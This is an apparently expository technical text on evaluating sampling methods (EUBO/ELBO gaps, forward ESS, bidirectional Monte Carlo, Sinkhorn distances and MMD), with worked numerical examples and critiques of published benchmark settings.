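The gap between the EUBO and the ELBO is zero only for a perfect sampler, and it is large for both kinds of bad sampler. The wide Gaussian has a moderate EUBO but an ELBO tens of thousands of nats below zero, while Sampler A has a moderate ELBO but a very large EUBO.

The gap also limits the missing mass M. By Pinsker's inequality, each of the two KL divergences is at least 2M², so their sum is at least 4M², and

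M ≤ ½ · √(EUBO − ELBO).

A gap of 0.04 nats therefore guarantees that the missing mass M is at most 0.1. Getting the corresponding guarantee from the ELBO alone requires knowing log Z. For the two-peak sampler with a 5% share, the gap is 0.52 nats, so M is at most 0.36; its true value is 0.25. At a gap of 4 nats or more, the inequality does not restrict M.

Even when log Z is unknown, differences between EUBOs on the same target are meaningful because they equal differences in forward KL. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (von Klitzing, Blessing et al., 2025) compared five ways of training a normalizing flow on the small peptide alanine tetrapeptide. The flow trained on the reverse KL had the highest reverse ESS, 75%, but also the worst EUBO, about one nat above the best, so selecting by reverse ESS would have picked the flow with the largest forward KL.

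### Where the target samples come from

Samples are easy to draw from a mixture of Gaussians, but other targets can require a long simulation. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) sampled its discrete targets with the Swendsen–Wang algorithm, an MCMC method that changes whole clusters of variables at once. After 65,536 warm-up steps, the algorithm ran for another 16.8 million steps and kept one state in every 1,024, which gave 16,384 samples.

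For other targets, nobody has a way to get true samples. In *Adaptive Destruction Processes for Diffusion Samplers*, Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion sampler to choose inputs for an image generator so that the pictures would match a text prompt. They had no true samples of such inputs, so they could report an ELBO but not an EUBO. Choi and colleagues point out that the EUBO cannot guide training in such a setting either, so they report the scores at the end of training rather than the best ones reached during training.

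Substitute samples can be worse than none. Suppose the reference samples come from an MCMC run that is stuck in the same region S as the sampler. If the sampler copies the target perfectly within S, every weight equals Zπ(S), so the supposed upper bound is

log Z + log π(S),

which is below log Z and equal to the ELBO. The gap is zero, and the guarantee above would certify a sampler that may have lost most of the target.

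The batch of true samples must be large enough to include the missing mode. A batch of 2,000 contains about 50 samples from B's missing mode, give or take 7, so B's estimated EUBO varies by about 60 nats, which is harmless. But if the missing mode had a weight of 0.1%, 14% of batches would contain no sample from it, and their EUBO would look almost perfect.

### Path weights loosen the upper bound too

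For a diffusion sampler, the path EUBO averages log w̄ over histories that the backward process B invents for the target samples. It equals

log Z + KL(π‖q) + E_π( KL(invented histories ‖ the sampler's real histories) ).

The last term is slack. The perfect one-step sampler whose path ELBO fell 0.35 nats below log Z has a path EUBO 0.65 nats above log Z, so the gap between the two bounds is one nat even though the sampler has no error.

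The slack depends on the design of the sampler, so comparisons between designs can mislead. Blessing and colleagues found that on a 784-dimensional target built from pictures of clothing, Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture samplers had lower EUBOs than most other methods despite having collapsed. They attribute this to the extra slack in the path bound, which samplers with a computable density do not have. Choi and colleagues compare ELBOs and EUBOs only between samplers that share the same diffusion process.

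The EUBO and the 2-Wasserstein distance can rank samplers differently, even when they are versions of the same one. Gritsaev and colleagues computed both measures for several versions of a diffusion sampler trained on a two-dimensional target with 40 modes. The 2-Wasserstein distance reflects how far one would have to move the samples to match true ones. A version with a fixed backward process had an EUBO of 7.0 and a distance of 28.3. A version that also trained the backward process, but very slowly, had an EUBO of 61 and a distance of 21.8. Lower is better for both measures, so the first version is better by EUBO but worse by distance. A poor match between the forward and backward processes could explain the high EUBO without any loss of sample quality, although the two measures also weigh errors differently.

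The slack disappears if only one path leads to each output. Choi and colleagues note that this is true of autoregressive models, which build a sequence by adding each new symbol at the end. The slack returns if a model can add symbols at either end, because up to 2^(N−1) paths then lead to the same sequence of length N.

### The forward effective sample size

The forward ESS, 1/(E_π(w) · E_π(1/w)), averages the weight over the target samples, whereas the EUBO averages its logarithm. The weight is around e^18,000 in B's lost mode, so a single target sample from there makes the score effectively zero. A also scores zero, and C scores only 0.01. The forward ESS therefore shows that something is wrong but does not separate the loss of one mode from the loss of 39.

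Blessing and colleagues report a forward ESS for eight samplers in the 50-dimensional benchmark, and all eight values are 0.000. The samplers include the single Gaussian that had collapsed onto one mode and a diffusion sampler that spread its draws almost evenly over all 40. Blessing and colleagues conclude that the ELBO and EUBO are more informative because they vary more continuously.

### The forward estimate of Z

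Target samples also provide an estimate of the normalising constant. Since γ = Zπ,

E_π(q/γ) = ∫ π(x) · q(x)/(Zπ(x)) dx = (1/Z) ∫ q(x) dx = 1/Z,

where the integrals run over the support of π. The forward estimate of Z is therefore 1/E_π(q/γ). The last step requires only that q has all its mass inside the target's support. A collapsed sampler meets this condition, so its forward estimate is correct however many modes it has lost.

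For sampler A, one target sample in 40 falls in the mode that A copies, where q/γ = 40. The other samples contribute almost nothing, so the average is 1, as it should be. A batch of 2,000 will contain about 50 samples from that mode, give or take 7, so the error in log Z is typically about 0.1. B's error is below 0.01. C's is typically a few tenths of a nat, because its average depends on rare target samples far out in the tails. Ranking the samplers by this error would therefore give the same order as the ELBO.

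The collapsed Gaussian in Blessing and colleagues' benchmark had a forward error of only 0.185. On the benchmark's clothing target, the collapsed methods had the smallest errors in both the forward and the reverse estimates. The forward estimate does detect mass that the sampler places outside the target's support. In that case, the integral of q over that support is less than 1, so the estimate of Z is too high.

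The forward estimate helps detect collapse when compared with the reverse estimate, E_q(w). Xu showed that the reverse estimate converges to Zπ(S) for a sampler confined to S, so dividing it by the forward estimate gives π(S) without a separate value for Z. For the collapsed Gaussian, the reverse estimate of log Z was off by 3.66 nats, close to log 40 = 3.69, while the forward estimate was nearly right. Like any comparison of normalising constants, this one does not detect weight misallocation.

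### Bracketing log Z with one exact sample

When log Z is unknown, a single exact sample from the target can be enough to bracket it. Bidirectional Monte Carlo, introduced in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse et al., 2015), does this by running annealed importance sampling, or the related sequential Monte Carlo, in both directions.

The forward run goes from the easy distribution to the target, and its path weight w̄ has mean Z. A positive quantity rarely exceeds its mean by a large factor (Markov's inequality), so

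P(log w̄ ≥ log Z + b) ≤ e^(−b).

The backward run starts from the exact target sample and goes through the same distributions in reverse. Under this run 1/w̄ has mean 1/Z, and the same inequality gives

P(log w̄ ≤ log Z − b) ≤ e^(−b).

The forward run therefore gives a probable lower bound on log Z, and the backward run gives a probable upper bound. Each bound is violated by more than 3 nats at most 5% of the time. Averaging log w̄ over many backward runs from independent target samples gives the path EUBO of the annealing procedure. Slower annealing usually brings the lower and upper bounds closer.

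An exact posterior sample is easy to get for simulated data. If one draws parameters from the prior and then generates data from them, those parameters are an exact sample from the posterior given that data. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2016) stresses that lower and upper bounds are most useful together, and that upper bounds are harder to obtain.

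The upper bound can also replace log Z in the ELBO's coverage guarantee, π(S) ≥ e^(−g). This weakens the guarantee but protects it against a reference value of log Z that is too low.

However, one exact sample cannot test every mode. Suppose the annealing procedure reaches only one of the 40 modes. The exact sample lies in another mode 39 times out of 40, and the bounds are then far apart. If it lies in the covered mode, both runs agree on log Z − 3.69, and the error goes undetected. If the procedure instead misses only one mode, the two runs agree 39 times out of 40, on a value 0.025 nats too low. The bracket is then accurate for log Z but does not reveal the missing mode.

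Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues applied two-sided bounds to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). The target is the distribution of a model's outputs, reweighted by a score for some property such as sentiment. Their sampler extends many partial texts at once and uses learned "twist" functions to predict which ones will score well. Running sequential Monte Carlo in both directions gives lower and upper bounds on log Z, which they use to estimate the KL divergence between a sampler and the target in both directions. For some tasks, an exact target sample is easy to obtain. For example, if a model writes a passage and the task is to sample beginnings given its ending, the original beginning is an exact sample.

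## Entropic optimal transport distances

Optimal transport measures how far a set of points from the sampler would have to move to become a set of points from the target. It requires only these two sets, whereas the ELBO, the EUBO and the effective sample sizes require the sampler's density or its path weights. It therefore works for any sampler and has no path slack to distort comparisons between designs.

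### The cheapest matching

Take n draws from the sampler and n samples from the target, and pair each draw with a different target sample. The cost of a matching is the average squared distance within its pairs. The lowest cost over all matchings is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets. For whole distributions, a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) replaces the matching, where x follows q and y follows π:

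W₂²(q, π) = min E‖x − y‖².

The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of this quantity, but papers in this literature usually report the squared distance. Blessing and colleagues include the square root in their formula, yet their scores on the forty-mode target range from about 3,000 to 46,000. The target's means are at most 566 units apart, so these scores must be squared distances.

Suppose the sampler's draws are at 0 and 2 on a line and the target samples are at 1 and 3. The squared distances are:

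| | Target sample at 1 | Target sample at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw at 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Draw at 2 | 1 | 1 |

Matching 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 gives a mean squared distance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Matching 0 with 3 and 2 with 1 gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so the squared transport distance is the smaller value, 1. For n points, standard exact algorithms take on the order of n³ steps, which is 8 billion for 2,000 points and about 4 trillion for 16,000.

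### Adding entropy

In 2013, Marco Cuturi proposed a faster approximation for machine learning. It lets each draw split its mass among several target samples. A transport plan is then a table of numbers Pᵢⱼ, the mass that goes from draw i to target sample j, in which every row and every column adds up to 1/n. The Sinkhorn distance comes from the plan that minimises

Σ Cᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ − ε H(P), where H(P) = −Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ.

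C is the table of costs. The entropy H(P) is larger when the plan spreads its mass over more pairs, and ε sets how much spreading counts. The best plan always has the form

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ · e^(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) · vⱼ,

with one multiplier for each row and one for each column. The Sinkhorn iterations find these multipliers. They start from the table e^(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), rescale each row to its correct total, then rescale each column to its correct total. The second step disturbs the row totals, so the algorithm repeats both steps until all totals are right.

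For the four costs above, with ε = 4, the plan develops like this:

| | 0 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 3 | Totals still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table | 0.779 | 0.105 | 0.779 | 0.779 | all |
| Rows rescaled | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.250 | 0.250 | columns: 0.690, 0.310 |
| Columns rescaled | 0.319 | 0.096 | 0.181 | 0.404 | rows: 0.415, 0.585 |
| Rows rescaled | 0.384 | 0.116 | 0.155 | 0.345 | columns: 0.539, 0.461 |
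| Columns rescaled | 0.356 | 0.126 | 0.144 | 0.374 | rows: 0.482, 0.518 |
| Limit | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.366 | none |

Each rescaling processes every entry once, so the computation per round grows with the square of the number of samples. The table has 4 million entries for 2,000 samples per side, 256 million for 16,000 and 10 billion for 100,000.

### Choosing ε

A large ε biases the result. The limiting plan in the example has an average cost of 2.08, twice the true minimum, because it sends 27% of the mass between the wrong pairs. At ε = 1, the cost is 1.07. In general, the plan's cost exceeds the true minimum by at most ε log n. For 2,000 samples, this bound is 7.6 at ε = 1 and 0.008 at ε = 0.001, which is negligible when scores are in the thousands.

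A small ε makes the iterations converge slowly. In the example, each round eventually removes about 79% of the remaining error at ε = 4, but only 7% at ε = 1. A small ε also causes numerical underflow. Two independent draws from the same mode of the forty-mode target have a squared distance of about 100, so with ε = 0.001 the starting entry for this pair is about e^(−100,000), which a computer rounds to zero. Software avoids this by storing the logarithms of the multipliers.

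The iteration still converges slowly when computed with logarithms, especially for transfers between modes. Suppose a target has two equal modes, the cost of moving between them is 230, and a sampler puts 70% of its draws in the first. The correct plan moves 20% of the mass to the second. At ε = 0.001, the entries for these moves start at e^(−230,000) and grow by a factor of about 2.3 each round, so they need about 270,000 rounds to become significant. If the program stops earlier, it returns a plan that keeps each draw in its own mode, has the wrong totals, and has a transport cost near zero.

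This may have happened in *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges*, which uses ε = 0.001. One of its targets is the Ising model, a 16-by-16 lattice of spins that point up or down. The transport cost between two configurations is their Hamming distance, the number of sites at which they differ. The paper also reports the magnetisation error, the average error in the mean spin, where up counts as 1 and down as −1. Correcting a mean spin by m requires flipping at least a fraction m/2 of the spins, so with 256 sites no valid plan can cost less than 128 times the magnetisation error. At one temperature, a sampler had an average magnetisation error of 0.40, which implies a cost of roughly 50 or more, but its reported Sinkhorn distance was 4.3. The most likely explanation is that the plan had not converged, which would make the score nearly insensitive to weight misallocation.

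The distance still detects support loss. If the sampler never enters a mode, the target samples there can only receive mass from elsewhere, so even an early plan includes the long moves. At the lowest temperature in the same paper, nearly all spins align, and the two main configurations differ at almost all 256 sites. If a sampler produces only one of them, the plan has to move half the mass to the other, at a transport cost of about 128. The samplers that collapsed completely scored between 126 and 128.

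### The Sinkhorn divergence

With entropy in the plan, even a perfect match has a positive transport cost. If both sets consist of the points 1 and 3, the plan at ε = 4 still sends 27% of the mass to the wrong point, and its cost is 1.08 instead of zero. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this self-cost:

S_ε(q, π) = W_ε(q, π) − ½ W_ε(q, q) − ½ W_ε(π, π),

where W_ε is the minimum of the entropic objective. In the example, both self-costs are 1.08 and the entropy terms cancel, so the divergence is 2.08 − 1.08 = 1.00. This is exactly the true squared distance, because the target samples are the sampler's draws shifted by one unit.

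Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved that for standard costs on a bounded region this quantity is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. They also described its two extremes. As ε goes to zero, it becomes the ordinary transport cost. As ε grows, the plan ignores the costs and pairs points at random, and the divergence tends to

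E c(x, y) − ½ E c(x, x′) − ½ E c(y, y′),

where c is the cost, and x′ and y′ are further independent draws from q and π. This is a kernel distance, the family to which MMD belongs. For squared Euclidean costs, it reduces to the squared distance between the two means. With a very large ε, a sampler could therefore put every draw at the target's mean, reproduce none of its modes, and score almost zero.

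The correction matters little at the values of ε used for high-dimensional targets. If ε is 1 and each point's nearest neighbour is at a squared distance of 50 or more, matching a batch to itself pairs almost every point with itself, so the self-cost is practically zero. The correction also does not reduce the random differences between two independent batches, which are a much larger problem.

### Two peaks and forty modes

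If a sampler lacks mass at a distance D from the modes it covers, transport costs roughly the missing mass times D². The two-peak target, with areas of 7 and 3 and a separation of 10, shows how this differs from the EUBO:

| Share of draws from the right peak | Missing mass | EUBO | Squared 2-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 2.63 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.29 | 3.08 | 23 |
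| 0.1% | 0.299 | 3.76 | 24 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 16.7 | 24 |

The transport cost follows the missing mass closely and hardly changes when the last few draws disappear. (It is somewhat below mass times 100 because the cheapest plan moves the draws on the near side of the left peak.)

In the forty-mode example, the transport cost for sampler A is about 52,000 if A copies a typical mode, because 39/40 of its mass must move an average squared distance of about 53,300. The cost is about 1,300 for sampler B, where 1/40 of the mass must move, and 50 · 0.3² = 4.5 for sampler C, where the modes only need to shrink.

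| | A: one mode | B: 39 modes | C: all modes, too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 |
| EUBO | about 26,000 | about 450 | 2.9 |
| Squared 2-Wasserstein | about 52,000 | about 1,300 | 4.5 |

This is the desired order, and A's transport cost is 39 times B's, which is also the ratio of their missing masses. But these values are for the whole distributions, and an evaluation with a few thousand samples does not reproduce them.

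### What a perfect sampler would score

Two independent batches of samples from the target never match exactly, so even a perfect sampler has a positive score. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* reports this finite-sample floor for several targets. It is 875 ± 86 for a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions, with 16,000 samples, and 65 for a ten-dimensional funnel-shaped target, with 2,000 samples, although the funnel has no separate modes.

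Blessing and colleagues use only 2,000 samples on the forty-mode target. The target's definition allows a rough estimate of the floor at that sample size, but this estimate is not a published measurement.

Each mode receives an average of 50 of the 2,000 samples, with a standard deviation of 7, so the difference between two batches' counts for the same mode has a standard deviation of 9.9 and a mean absolute value of 7.9. Summing the surpluses over the 40 modes gives 40 · 7.9/2 = 158 samples, or 7.9% of the mass, that must change modes. The optimal plan moves them between nearby modes where possible, which reduces the average squared distance from 53,300 to roughly 40,000. These moves alone contribute about 0.079 · 40,000 ≈ 3,200 to the transport objective.

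The samples that stay in their own mode add comparatively little to the total. Two random draws from one mode have a squared distance of about 100, and a good matching among 50 of them reduces this to roughly 70. The total is still a little over 3,000.

The same calculation for 16,000 samples gives about 1,200, somewhat above the published 875. The transport cost due to uneven counts is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so scaling the published value to 2,000 samples gives about 2,500. With either estimate, the floor is about twice B's true cost of 1,300 or more, and several hundred times C's 4.5.

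With the mode missing, about 9% of the mass has to move instead of about 8%, which raises B's score roughly 500 above the floor. The increase is less than 1,300 because the random surpluses partly fill the missing mode. A perfect sampler's score would vary by about 400 between pairs of batches, so a single evaluation could easily miss B's fault. Counting the draws in each mode would reveal it, because one mode would have none where about 50 were expected. C's fault would add only about 25 to its score.

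With 16,000 samples, B would stand out, at roughly 600 above a baseline whose reported spread is 86. Reducing the floor to a tenth of B's true cost would require more than a million samples per side and a cost matrix with over a trillion entries.

This assumes that the iterations have converged. If a program stops early, the distance it reports may leave out the contribution from uneven counts, which would lower the floor but also hide real errors in the mode weights. At ε = 1, transfers between two of the forty modes would typically take on the order of 100,000 iterations to appear in the plan.

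### Sample size and dimension

Part of the floor is hard to lower by adding samples because, in d > 4 dimensions, the 2-Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a batch of n samples from it can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d). In 50 dimensions, halving that distance could take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many samples.

The entropy term improves the rate. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences*, proved that for smooth costs on a bounded region the error shrinks like 1/√n in every dimension. However, the constant in front of this rate grows like

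e^(κ/ε) · (1 + ε^(−⌊d/2⌋)),

where κ is at least the largest possible cost. The cube that contains the forty means has a squared diagonal of 320,000. With ε = 1, the guarantee for that cube includes a factor of at least e^(320,000).

Mena and Niles-Weed (2019), in *Statistical bounds for entropic optimal transport*, removed the exponential factor from the bound for squared distances and also covered unbounded distributions such as Gaussians. Their bound still contains the target's spread σ raised to the power ⌈5d/2⌉ + 6, which is 131 in 50 dimensions. With a spread of about 20 per coordinate and ε = 1, this factor is above 10¹⁵⁰.

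These are worst-case upper bounds, and the real errors are far smaller, but the bounds give no practical assurance at the ε values in use. They would become useful only if ε were comparable to the squared size of the whole target, and an ε that large would blur the modes together.

The forty-mode floor combines two errors that shrink at different rates. The error from uneven sample counts across modes involves only 40 locations, so it falls like 1/√n. The error within each mode falls much more slowly because the samples are 50-dimensional, and eight times as many samples would only reduce it from roughly 70 to 60.

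### What the distance rewards

Like the EUBO, the transport score increases with both the amount of missing mass and its distance. Losing 0.3% of the target at a distance of 100 adds about 30 to the score, while losing one of two equal modes five standard deviations apart adds only about 9. In 100 dimensions, C's excess width also adds about 9, so the score alone can't be used to distinguish excess width from a lost mode.

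The distance can also be lower for a sampler that misses every mode. Suppose a sampler puts every draw at the average of the forty means, where the target has practically no probability. Its squared distance is about 26,000, half of A's, even though A reproduces one mode perfectly, because the central point is closer, on average, to the target's modes.

All these values depend on the choice of distance. Changing a coordinate's units so that its values are ten times larger multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by 100. Two copies of the same molecular shape can be far apart if one is rotated, unless they are aligned first. The Hamming distance has a similar problem with shifted patterns. If the rows of a lattice alternate between up and down, shifting the pattern by one row changes every site, so the two versions are as far apart as possible.

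### Settings in recent papers

Papers use the name "Sinkhorn distance" for several different evaluations. Blessing and colleagues use squared Euclidean costs, ε = 0.001 and 2,000 samples. Choi and colleagues use the same cost and sample size, but set ε to 1. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* uses Hamming costs, ε = 0.001 and 16,384 samples for its lattice models. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* varies the sample size by target, from 2,000 for the funnel to 16,000 for its mixtures and 100,000 for the five-dimensional Many Well target.

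Differences in sample size alone make scores from different papers incomparable. The best samplers in *Rethinking Losses* score about 2,100 on the 40-Gaussian mixture with 16,000 samples, more than twice the baseline. With 2,000 samples, the same score would be below the estimated floor. Choosing ε = 0.001 or ε = 1 matters much less than sample size once the plan has converged, but it changes how many iterations the program needs to converge.

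Papers also differ in when they measure the distance. Blessing and colleagues take the best of 100 evaluations from each run, which makes noisy scores look better than the end-of-training averages that Choi and colleagues report. Choi and colleagues cite this difference in timing to explain why their results for the existing sampler SCLD differ from the published ones. A score is therefore most informative next to a baseline that compares target samples with other target samples, using the same cost, ε, sample size and number of rounds.

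### Sliced Wasserstein distances

The sliced Wasserstein distance is faster to compute because it avoids the large table of pairwise distances. It projects both sets of points onto a random line, where the best matching pairs the points in sorted order. Averaging the squared difference between matched points, over all pairs and many random lines, gives the squared sliced Wasserstein distance. Each line requires only a projection and a sort, which takes about n log n steps, so 100,000 samples are manageable. The method doesn't require choosing ε or running an iterative solver.

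Projection also hides structure. In 50 dimensions, projecting onto a random line preserves on average one fiftieth of a squared distance, so A's score falls to around 1,000. B's score is much lower because the forty modes crowd together on a line, and mass from the missing mode's neighbours can fill the gap by moving slightly. By a rough calculation, B scores about 1, which is less than the difference of about 2 expected between two perfect batches of 2,000 samples.

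## Maximum Mean Discrepancy

Like optimal transport, Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) compares draws from the sampler with samples from the target and needs no densities. Optimal transport pairs up points, whereas MMD measures how far the average similarity between the two sets falls short of the average similarity within them.

A kernel k(x, y) supplies the similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

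k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/α),

which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth α controls how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. If x and x′ are independent draws from the sampler, and y and y′ are independent samples from the target, then

MMD²(q, π) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

### Estimating it from samples

The standard estimator comes from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012). It averages k over all pairs of different draws, adds the same average for the target samples, and subtracts twice the average over pairs of one draw and one target sample.

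Take the four points from the transport example, with draws at 0 and 2 and target samples at 1 and 3, and let α = 4. The two draws have a similarity of 0.368, and so do the two target samples. The four mixed pairs have similarities of 0.779, 0.105, 0.779 and 0.779, which average 0.6105. The estimate is

0.368 + 0.368 − 2 · 0.6105 = −0.485.

The true MMD² is never negative, but an unbiased estimate can be, because its average must be zero when the two distributions are equal. A biased version also counts each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1. This raises both within-set averages to 0.684 and the estimate to 0.147, and it ensures that the estimate is never negative.

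If the target samples are at 11 and 13 instead, the mixed similarities are nearly zero and the unbiased estimate is 0.736. Moving the target samples to 101 and 103 leaves the estimate at 0.736, although the squared transport distance rises from 121 to 10,201.

With n points on each side, the calculation takes about 2n² kernel evaluations, or 8 million for 2,000 points, and needs no iteration.

### When a score of zero means equality

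MMD is also the distance between the average feature vectors of two distributions, where φ(x) is the list of features of a point x. Statisticians call the average feature vector the mean embedding of the distribution. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) builds up MMD from this idea. If the only feature is x itself, the distance is the difference between the two distributions' means. With x² as a second feature, it also depends on their variances. Expanding the squared distance gives the formula above, with k(x, y) equal to the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y). The Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinite list of features, but we don't need to write them down because the formula uses only k.

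A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when q = π. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because its MMD depends only on means and covariances. With that kernel, MMD would be zero between a multimodal target and a single broad Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

Even with a characteristic kernel, a real difference can be too small to detect in a finite batch. Bischoff and colleagues compared a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. The MMD did not distinguish them with 50 samples per set, but its values had stabilized by 1,000 samples.

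### What a lost mode contributes

For well-separated modes, MMD² has a simple approximate form. Suppose that two points in the same mode have an average similarity a, and two points in different modes have an average similarity b. Write δⱼ = pⱼ − qⱼ for the error in the weight of mode j. If the sampler gets the shape of each mode right, then

MMD² = a Σⱼ δⱼ² + b Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢδⱼ.

The errors add up to zero, so the second sum equals −Σⱼ δⱼ², and

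MMD² = κ · Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)², where κ = a − b.

Gretton and colleagues derive the special case of plain categories, where a = 1 and b = 0.

In the forty-mode example, sampler A puts all its weight on one mode, and the sum of squares is 0.975. Sampler B omits one mode and slightly over-weights the other 39, and its sum of squares is 0.00064. With a typical κ of 0.63, the MMD is about 0.78 for A and 0.020 for B. A's MMD is 39 times B's, which is also the ratio of their missing masses.

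That agreement depends on how the errors are distributed. With only two modes, the sum of squares is 2M², where M is the missing mass, so MMD is proportional to M. On the two-peak target, MMD therefore rises smoothly as the right peak fades and barely changes when the last draws there disappear. But squaring makes many small errors count for much less than a few large ones with the same total. A sampler that drops one of two equal modes loses half the target, as does one that drops 20 of the forty modes and doubles the weight of the rest, but the sum of squares is 0.5 in the first case and only 0.025 in the second, where MMD is about 0.13.

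A sampler can score 0.13 without reproducing any of the forty modes. A broad Gaussian with the target's overall mean and spread has an MMD² of about κ/40, which is far below A's and the same as that of the sampler that covers half the modes. This probably explains why Blessing and colleagues report an MMD of 0.209 in their benchmark for the single Gaussian that collapsed on this target, when a copy of one mode should score about 0.8. If so, the value comes from before the collapse, as the Gaussian's EUBO does.

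The kernel can also help locate a missing mode. Gretton and colleagues define a witness function, whose value at any point t is the average similarity of t to one set minus its average similarity to the other. With a narrow kernel, 2,000 samples per set and sampler B, this value is about a/40 in the missing mode. In the other modes, chance differences between the sets are typically around a/200, so the missing mode stands out and can be found without a list of modes.

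### B's signal and the sampling noise

Gretton and colleagues also give a formula for the variance of the unbiased estimate when the two distributions are equal. For forty equal modes, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.44κ/n, or 0.00022κ with 2,000 samples from each distribution. B's expected score of 0.00064κ is a little under three times this standard deviation.

To test whether the MMD is larger than chance alone would produce, one can pool the two sets, shuffle the labels many times and compare the original MMD with the values recomputed after each shuffle. By a normal approximation, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect B in roughly 75–80% of evaluations. The transport distance could easily miss B at this sample size.

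The biased estimate has an extra term of about (2/n)(1 − E k(y, y′)), which is between 0.0006 and 0.001 for 2,000 samples, depending on the kernel. This exceeds B's signal of 0.0004. The extra term matters when a paper reports the score alone, but it matters little in a permutation test, because the shuffled values contain it too. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) found no perceptible difference in power between the two estimators.

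Blessing and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, but the formula they print includes each point's similarity to itself. For 2,000 samples, these terms add 2/1999 to MMD², so a perfect sampler would score about √0.001 = 0.032. The lowest MMD in their main results, 0.031, is consistent with this. On this scale, B would score about 0.037, and a perfect sampler's score would vary by about 0.0025 between batches. Squaring the score and subtracting 0.001 shows the size of an error better than comparing 0.037 with 0.032 directly.

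When target samples are plentiful, a linear-time version of MMD can replace the quadratic one. It averages estimates from small, non-overlapping groups of samples. With 2,000 samples, its noise would be about 15 times B's signal. It would need about four million samples per side to match the quadratic version's precision, and would then use roughly as many kernel evaluations. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) instead reduces computation by approximating the kernel's features.

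### Choosing the bandwidth

The true MMD approaches zero if the bandwidth α is tiny, because no two points count as similar, or if it is huge, because all points do. The common default is the median heuristic, which sets α from the median distance between points in the pooled samples.

In the forty-mode example, only one in 40 pairs of target samples comes from the same mode. Distances between modes therefore determine the median distance, which is about 230, or 53,300 when squared. Two points in the same mode have a squared distance of about 100, so a kernel with α = 53,300 gives them a similarity of 0.998. At that bandwidth, the width of each mode has almost no effect on the kernel's values.

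The table gives MMD² for the three faulty samplers at three bandwidths.

| | α = 100 | α = 230 | α = 53,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| A: one mode | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| B: 39 modes | 0.00024 | 0.00042 | 0.00040 |
| C: all modes, too wide | 0.00076 | 0.00031 | 0.0000002 |
| Noise (one standard deviation, 2,000 samples) | 0.00008 | 0.00014 | 0.00016 |

The widest kernel is a good choice for measuring only mode collapse, because C has lost no mode and scores practically zero, but it is a poor choice for checking whether the samples are right. At α = 100, C scores three times as high as B.

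The middle column matters because papers define the median heuristic in different ways. Reddi and colleagues divide the squared distance by the squared median distance, so α = 53,300 here. Blessing and colleagues divide by α and say only that they set α by the median heuristic, so it could be 230 or 53,300. A and B score almost the same either way, but C's score changes by a factor of more than a thousand.

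With a narrow kernel, the similarity between modes is zero whether they are 50 or 500 units apart, so the score is the same whether the sampler moved the missing weight to a neighbouring mode or to the far side of the space. A wide kernel keeps some information about how far the weight moved.

Another drawback of taking the median over the pooled samples is that the kernel then depends on the sampler being evaluated. Suppose a target has two equal modes. If the sampler covers both, about half of all pairs lie within a mode, and the median falls somewhere between the within-mode and between-mode distances. If the sampler loses one mode, 62.5% of the pooled pairs lie within a mode, and the median drops to the within-mode scale. The two samplers are therefore scored with different kernels. Computing the bandwidth once, from target samples alone, avoids this.

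The heuristic also has little theory behind it. Reddi and colleagues found that it gave the best power for detecting a shift between two Gaussians, but that much larger bandwidths worked better for detecting a shift between two Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel.

### Using several bandwidths

The simplest remedy is to average several kernels. MMD² is linear in the kernel, so the result is the average of the separate scores. An equal mix of α = 100 and α = 53,300 gives 0.00032 for B and 0.00038 for C, so it detects both faults but does not distinguish between them.

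Another option is to choose the bandwidth on one part of the data and compute the MMD on the rest, which leaves fewer samples for the comparison. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (MMDAgg; Schrab et al., 2021) avoids splitting the data. It computes an MMD for every bandwidth in a collection and declares a difference if any MMD exceeds its own threshold. Trying many bandwidths would normally produce more false alarms, so the procedure tightens all the thresholds together until the overall false-alarm rate is back at the chosen level. Small bandwidths make the test sensitive to local differences, such as C's excess width, and large ones make it sensitive to global differences.

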